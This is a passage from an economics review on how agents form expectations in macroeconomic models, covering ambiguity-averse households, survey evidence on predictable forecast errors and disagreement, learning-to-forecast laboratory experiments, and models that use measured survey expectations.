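| Jeloka and colleagues | Agents, about the initial population | The possible starting points, and the path from each | Date, own state |
| Lambrecht and Laurière | The analyst, about the parameters | Everything | Date, own state, population |

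In all of these models, agents still need to know the equilibrium. They no longer need to know the one true model, but they need the right set of models or the right prior, and they need to know how everybody else behaves. In the models with learning, they must also know how everybody else learns. It is plausible that a worker has a range in mind for the chance of finding a job, but a worker who has a prior over wealth distributions and knows that everybody else has the same prior is less plausible than one with rational expectations about next month's wage.

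A set or a prior can also be wrong. If the true probabilities lie outside the set, agents may do worse than the worst case they planned for. If the prior gives the true probabilities no weight, more data won't correct it. A larger set is more likely to contain the true probabilities, but agents then prepare for events that will almost never happen. In their numerical examples, Langner and colleagues use all transition probabilities within a certain distance of a reference estimate, so somebody has to choose both the estimate and the distance.

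The models with small policies have them partly because they make assumptions that don't hold in economies with common shocks. They assume that the population follows a fixed path, that agents don't observe the population, or that it affects them only through a predictable pattern.

Caution becomes much easier to model if agents apply it to prices instead of populations. Take the household that believes the interest rate moves back towards a long-run level, and suppose it knows only that this level is between 8% and 12%. Its HJB equation then contains the term

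$$\min_{8\%\le\theta_0\le12\%}\ \theta_1(\theta_0-p)\,\partial_p\widehat U,$$

where $p$ is the interest rate and $\theta_1$ is the speed at which it returns. The value function has the same arguments as before, so the problem stays small. A household with savings usually gains from higher rates ($\partial_p\widehat U>0$) and plans on a long-run level of 8%, while a household in debt plans on 12%. They behave as if they disagreed about the future, although they have seen the same prices and accept the same range.

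## How do people forecast prices in surveys and experiments?

The last section ended with a household that accepts any long-run interest rate between 8% and 12%. It is easy to model, but so are households that trust one number or re-estimate a rule every year, so choosing between them requires evidence on how people forecast. Economists get this evidence mainly by surveying people about their expectations and by running laboratory experiments, in which they pay participants to predict a price that the participants' own predictions help to set.

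### Testing whether forecast errors are predictable

Under rational expectations, nobody can predict a person's forecast errors from information the person already had. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, turned this into a simple regression. Let $F_tx_{t+h}$ be the average forecast, made in quarter $t$, of a variable $x$ in quarter $t+h$:

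$$x_{t+h}-F_tx_{t+h}=\beta_0+\beta_1\big(F_tx_{t+h}-F_{t-1}x_{t+h}\big)+\text{noise}.$$

The left side is the forecast error and the bracket is the latest revision. If forecasters are rational and have full information, $\beta_1=0$. If $\beta_1>0$, they revise too little, and if $\beta_1<0$, they revise too much.

For US inflation, they estimated a $\beta_1$ of about 1.2, using a quarterly survey of some 40 professional forecasters. When the average forecast rose by one point, inflation typically came in 1.2 points above the new forecast, so forecasters had made less than half the necessary revision. In the earlier *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?*, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2008) found that average forecast errors take between six months and a year to halve after an economic shock.

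An average forecast that adjusts slowly doesn't prove that any forecaster is irrational. Suppose inflation changes by an unknown amount, and each forecaster sees a signal equal to that change plus a private error that is just as variable. Each forecaster's best forecast is half of their signal. If the true change is 2, the signals average 2 and the forecasts average 1. The average forecast has risen by 1 and is still 1 too low, so the error equals the revision and $\beta_1=1$. No forecaster could have done better, because none sees the others' signals. Coibion and Gorodnichenko therefore read their result as evidence of limited information, not irrationality.

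To test rationality, one has to compare each person's errors with that same person's revisions. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, did this for 22 series of professional forecasts, some going back to 1968. The coefficient was positive for the average forecast in 17 series, but negative for individuals in 14. Some of their estimates, for forecasts three quarters ahead:

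| Variable | $\beta_1$, average forecast | $\beta_1$, individuals | Disagreement (standard deviation, percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation (GDP price index) | 1.41 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Federal funds rate (overnight loans between US banks) | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Ten-year US government bond rate | −0.02 | −0.19 | 0.37 |
| Rate on the safest corporate bonds | −0.01 | −0.22 | 0.50 |
| Growth in new house building | 0.40 | −0.23 | 8.35 |

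Forecasters can over-react individually even though their average forecast under-reacts. Bordalo and colleagues estimate that forecasters respond to news 50% more strongly than they should, on average. In the example, each forecaster would then move by 0.75 of the signal instead of half. After a true change of 2, the average forecast rises by 1.5 and is still 0.5 too low, so its coefficient is +1/3. But a high signal is partly private error, and a forecaster who responds too strongly to it tends to end up too high, so the individual coefficient is −1/3.

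This explanation, based on diagnostic expectations, fails for short-term interest rates, where individuals under-react too. Jeff Fuhrer finds that individual under-reaction to new information is the most robust pattern in two surveys of professionals and one of US consumers. So it is risky to assume general over-reaction when modeling households that forecast interest rates.

### Would anyone have forecast better?

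Economists run these regressions with hindsight. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, asked whether a forecaster could have used them at the time. They estimated each bias from the first 40 quarters of data, used the estimate to correct the next average forecast, and repeated this every quarter with the data then available. The table shows how two corrections would have changed the average squared error.

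| Variable | Correction based on the latest revision | Correction for forecasts that are always too high or too low |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation (GDP price index) | 2% worse | 42% worse |
| Real GDP growth | 12% worse | 4% worse |
| Unemployment | 25% worse | 3% worse |
| Federal funds rate | 20% better | 6% better |
| Ten-year government bond rate | No change | 30% better |

For most variables other than interest rates, the corrections would have made forecasts worse. Such tests use less data, so they can miss a small, stable bias, but Eva and Winkler think it more likely that the biases change over time. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, a summary of a 2025 working paper by Frydman and Tabor, supports this view. The inflation coefficient was 1.12 in the 1970s, with a large margin of error, and only 0.07 between 1980 and 2019, so much of the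 well-known under-reaction comes from the 1970s.

*Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts* (Hajdini and Kurmann, 2024) shows that rational forecasts can have stable, predictable errors when the economy switches between regimes. Suppose a house is worth 100 in normal times and 50 in a crisis, and every year there is a 10% chance of a crisis. The rational forecast is 95. In every normal year the price is 5 higher than forecast, and an economist with ten crisis-free years of data would conclude that buyers are too pessimistic. The usual tests can therefore reject rational expectations even when people have them, in an economy like the double-well example.

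The errors in interest rate forecasts are harder to excuse. For more than three decades, professionals' average forecasts were about half a percentage point too high, because rates kept falling and forecasters adjusted only partly. People would make this error if they believed that the interest rate returns to a long-run level and revised their estimate of that level slowly. Someone with a firm initial belief could make such errors for a very long time even while updating it by Bayes' rule, so the bias alone doesn't show that forecasters are irrational.

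Vedolin, Molavi and Tahbaz-Salehi (2023), in *Imperfect Financial Expectations*, find that when the three-month interest rate is high, forecasts of its future level tend to be too high. They explain this by assuming that people can only use models with a few hidden factors and learn the best-fitting model of that size. If the true process has more factors, people never learn it, however much data they have. The result is a restricted perceptions equilibrium of the kind that a simple price rule produces in a mean field game.

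### Disagreement

Models with a single perceived law of motion give everybody the same forecast, but professional forecasters disagree even though they see the same published data. Their forecasts of short-term interest rates three quarters ahead have a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points across forecasters, a little under half the typical error of the average forecast. In more than half of all quarters, fewer than 80% of them revised their forecasts of the ten-year rate in the same direction.

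Households disagree about future inflation far more than economists do. At the end of 2002, according to Gregory Mankiw, Ricardo Reis and Justin Wolfers, the middle half of economists' inflation forecasts for 2003 ranged from 1.5% to 2.5%, while the middle half of the public's ranged from 0% to 5%. Some of this disagreement comes from people's own experiences. Moll cites evidence that people who have been refused credit become more pessimistic about inflation, unemployment and share prices as well as about credit.

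People's forecasts of their own wages and job prospects differ partly because they know different things about themselves. Andrew Caplin and colleagues linked a Danish survey to administrative records and found that people see much less risk in their own earnings than economists estimate from the records. Workers know things about their prospects that the records don't include, so part of what economists measure as risk is differences between workers that the workers themselves foresee. But Andreas Mueller, Johannes Spinnewijn and Giorgio Topa found that unemployed workers, especially the long-term unemployed, are too optimistic about finding a job and don't lower their estimate as the months pass. They learn more slowly than the Bayesian worker in the last section, whose estimate fell from 40% to 33% after one month of failure.

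Luis Armona, Andreas Fuster and Basit Zafar ran an experiment on house price forecasts inside a survey. They told a random group of respondents how much local prices had changed. People who learned that prices had risen more than they thought raised their forecast for the next year. House price growth tends to persist for a while, so they were right to raise it, but they raised it too little. They also failed to expect the reversal in growth that usually follows over the next several years. A household that forecasts this way underestimates price growth at the start of a boom and overestimates it at the end.

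### Forecasting in the laboratory

Surveys can't show what would have happened if people had expected something else. In a learning-to-forecast experiment, the participants' only task is to predict a price, and a computer then calculates the price from their average prediction. The economist knows the rational forecast exactly and can change how prices respond to beliefs.

Hommes (2011) reviews these experiments. In one of them, Peter Heemeijer, Cars Hommes and others put participants in groups of six and used two rules, in which $\bar p^e$ is the average forecast:

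$$p=60-\tfrac{20}{21}(\bar p^e-60)+\varepsilon\qquad\text{or}\qquad p=60+\tfrac{20}{21}(\bar p^e-60)+\varepsilon.$$

The shock $\varepsilon$ is tiny, and the rational forecast is 60 under both rules. The first rule has negative feedback, like Muth's crop market, where higher expected prices lead to lower actual prices. The second has positive feedback, like a market for shares or houses.

With negative feedback, prices settled near 60 within a few rounds. With positive feedback, participants' forecasts soon converged, but not on the rational forecast, and prices drifted in long waves above and below 60. Other researchers have found the same difference with larger groups, longer forecasting horizons, and forecasts of returns instead of prices.

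The size of the forecast errors explains much of the difference. If the average forecast is 50, the price under negative feedback is 69.5, and everybody sees an error of almost 20. Under positive feedback the price is 50.5. Participants learn very little from an error of half a point, although their average forecast is ten points from the rational value. By the earlier formula for the speed of learning, participants who averaged all past prices would need roughly ten billion rounds to close two thirds of the gap.

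Participants don't average all past prices, though. Mikhail Anufriev and Hommes found that four simple rules describe them well, provided that people keep switching to whichever has recently predicted best. The last two columns show what happens without shocks if everybody sticks to one rule:

| Forecast for the next price | Positive feedback | Negative feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive: move 65% of the way from the last forecast to the last price | The gap to 60 halves every 22 rounds | The gap shrinks by about three quarters each round |
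| Weak trend: last price plus 0.4 times its last change | The gap halves about every 8 rounds | Swings grow by 58% each round |
| Strong trend: last price plus 1.3 times its last change | Long waves that keep growing | Swings more than double each round |
| Anchor: halfway between the last price and the long-run average, plus the last change | Waves of about 8 rounds that fade very slowly | Swings almost double each round |

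(The last row takes the long-run average to be 60.) Under negative feedback, people who follow a trend make very large errors and stop following it, so most switch to the adaptive rule and the price settles. Under positive feedback, a trend continues as long as people follow it, so the trend rules predict well and more people adopt them. Prices then overshoot until a turning point makes the rules fail.

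Colasante, Alfarano and Camacho-Cuena compared this switching model with a second learning algorithm on data from both kinds of market. Both models described short-run prices fairly well, but the second better reproduced individuals' longer-run expectations. A good fit to prices therefore doesn't show which forecasting rule people use, and the rule matters when they choose a mortgage or save for retirement.

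These experiments use small groups of students, so their results may not hold for a whole economy, and most leave the trading to a computer. But in a positive-feedback asset market, prices strayed further from the fundamental value when participants chose how much to buy, whether or not they also made forecasts, than when they only made forecasts. Some bubbles reached three times the fundamental value.

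### Do survey answers measure beliefs?

Respondents who don't know the answer tend to report probabilities closer to 50%. Suppose a household thinks there is a 4% chance of inflation above 10% and a 96% chance of inflation above zero, but reports a number 30% of the way from its belief to 50%. It answers 18% to the first question and 82% to the second, so it seems far too worried about inflation in one answer and far too relaxed in the other, though its beliefs are the same. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber, whom Moll cites, asked people how sure they were of their stated probabilities and found that the least sure gave the answers most compressed towards 50%. Some of the measured disagreement therefore reflects confusion rather than different beliefs. Moll concludes that researchers should keep using the answers but interpret them with care, especially on subjects that people rarely think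 about.

Noise in reported forecasts can also look like over-reaction, because a slip that raises a forecast raises the revision and lowers the subsequent error. Bordalo and colleagues checked for this by comparing errors at one horizon with revisions at another, and still found over-reaction. They also considered whether professionals might shade their forecasts because being too high is worse for them than being too low. That would make the average error differ from zero. The average error differs from zero only for interest rates, where the long decline in rates is the likelier cause.

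A more serious objection for a model of behaviour is that people may not act on what they tell a surveyor. Stefano Giglio and colleagues surveyed wealthy clients of the investment company Vanguard and matched the answers to their accounts. Investors who expected a return on shares one percentage point higher held about 0.7 points more of their portfolio in shares. A textbook investor with ordinary risk aversion would hold about 6 points more. (The textbook share is the expected excess return divided by $\gamma\sigma^2$, with risk aversion $\gamma=4$ and a volatility $\sigma$ of 20%.)

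If half the variation in the answers were noise, the true response would be about twice as large, at 1.4 points. That is still far below 6, so noise can't explain the whole gap. The response was stronger among investors who were more confident, paid more attention to their accounts or traded more often. Most investors rarely trade, but when they do, changes in their beliefs help predict whether they buy or sell, and how much. In the house price experiment, respondents whose forecasts rose because of the information they received put more money into housing in an investment task.

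Beliefs therefore affect choices, but weakly and with a delay. This is a problem for the models in this literature, which replace rational expectations but keep full optimisation. If an HJB equation uses survey beliefs but includes no trading costs or limits on attention, households in the model will respond to their beliefs much more than real investors do.

### Putting measured expectations into a model

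Monika Piazzesi and Martin Schneider take people's forecasts from a survey, solve each group's decision problem given those forecasts, and find the prices at which markets clear today. They call the result a temporary equilibrium with measured expectations.

In a simple model of a loan market, half the households expect 8% inflation and the other half expect 2%. Each household calculates a real interest rate by subtracting the inflation it expects from the interest rate. It lends in proportion to how far this real rate is above 2%, or borrows in proportion to how far it is below. Lending equals borrowing at an interest rate of 7%. Households that expect high inflation then believe that the real cost of a loan is −1%, so they borrow from the others, who believe they are earning a real 5%. If everybody expected 5% inflation, the interest rate would still be 7%, but nobody would borrow or lend.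 Disagreement about inflation therefore creates debt in this market without changing the interest rate, which depends on the average forecast.

The method works well for explaining the past because it doesn't need a theory of why people held their expectations, but it can't by itself predict the effects of a new policy. If the central bank announces a plan to lower inflation, last month's survey still contains 8% and 2%, so the model still gives an interest rate of 7%. Moll's third criterion, which comes from the Lucas critique, rules out such fixed beliefs.

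Christopher Roth and colleagues try to get around this with hypothetical vignettes, which describe a policy to respondents and ask what they would then expect. Each new policy needs a new survey, but supporters reply that surveys are getting cheaper and that economists don't agree on how to model expectations anyway. Vignettes also record only what people think they would expect on hearing the news. Once the policy changes prices, people will see the new prices and revise their forecasts, so a model still needs an updating rule for later years.

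Surveys also don't provide enough information to solve an agent's problem. The HJB equation with perceived prices needs a full price process, including how uncertain prices are and how they would move in a slump. Survey respondents typically give a single forecast for a year ahead, so in practice economists have to choose a family of perceived processes and use the survey to set its parameters.

### What a replacement has to reproduce

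The best-documented finding is that people's forecasts persistently disagree, so a model needs people who learn from their own experiences or differ in some other permanent way. Its average forecasts should also lag behind large, unusual changes, as real forecasts did for inflation in the 1970s and for interest rates during their long fall. Finally, the same rules of behaviour should bring prices to the rational value in a crop market but allow long swings in a housing market. This excludes rules that are always nearly rational, which would not produce the housing swings, and fixed trend-following rules, which would not bring crop prices to the rational value.

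A model of expectations has to match how forecast errors develop after a shock as well as their average size. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) compares the paths of survey expectations after economic shocks with those implied by two standard models of under-reaction, cognitive discounting and a model in which people update their forecasts only occasionally. Neither model matches the surveys well.

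It is unclear whether individuals generally over-react or under-react, since Fuhrer reaches the opposite conclusion from Bordalo and colleagues using overlapping data. Predictable errors can come from a wrong model, missing information or sensible caution about a regime change, and the evidence rarely distinguishes among these causes. Most of the evidence comes from professionals forecasting one year ahead in ordinary times. The models require ordinary households' beliefs about wages, interest rates and house prices over decades, including how those beliefs would change in a crisis or after a reform, and economists have the least data on these.
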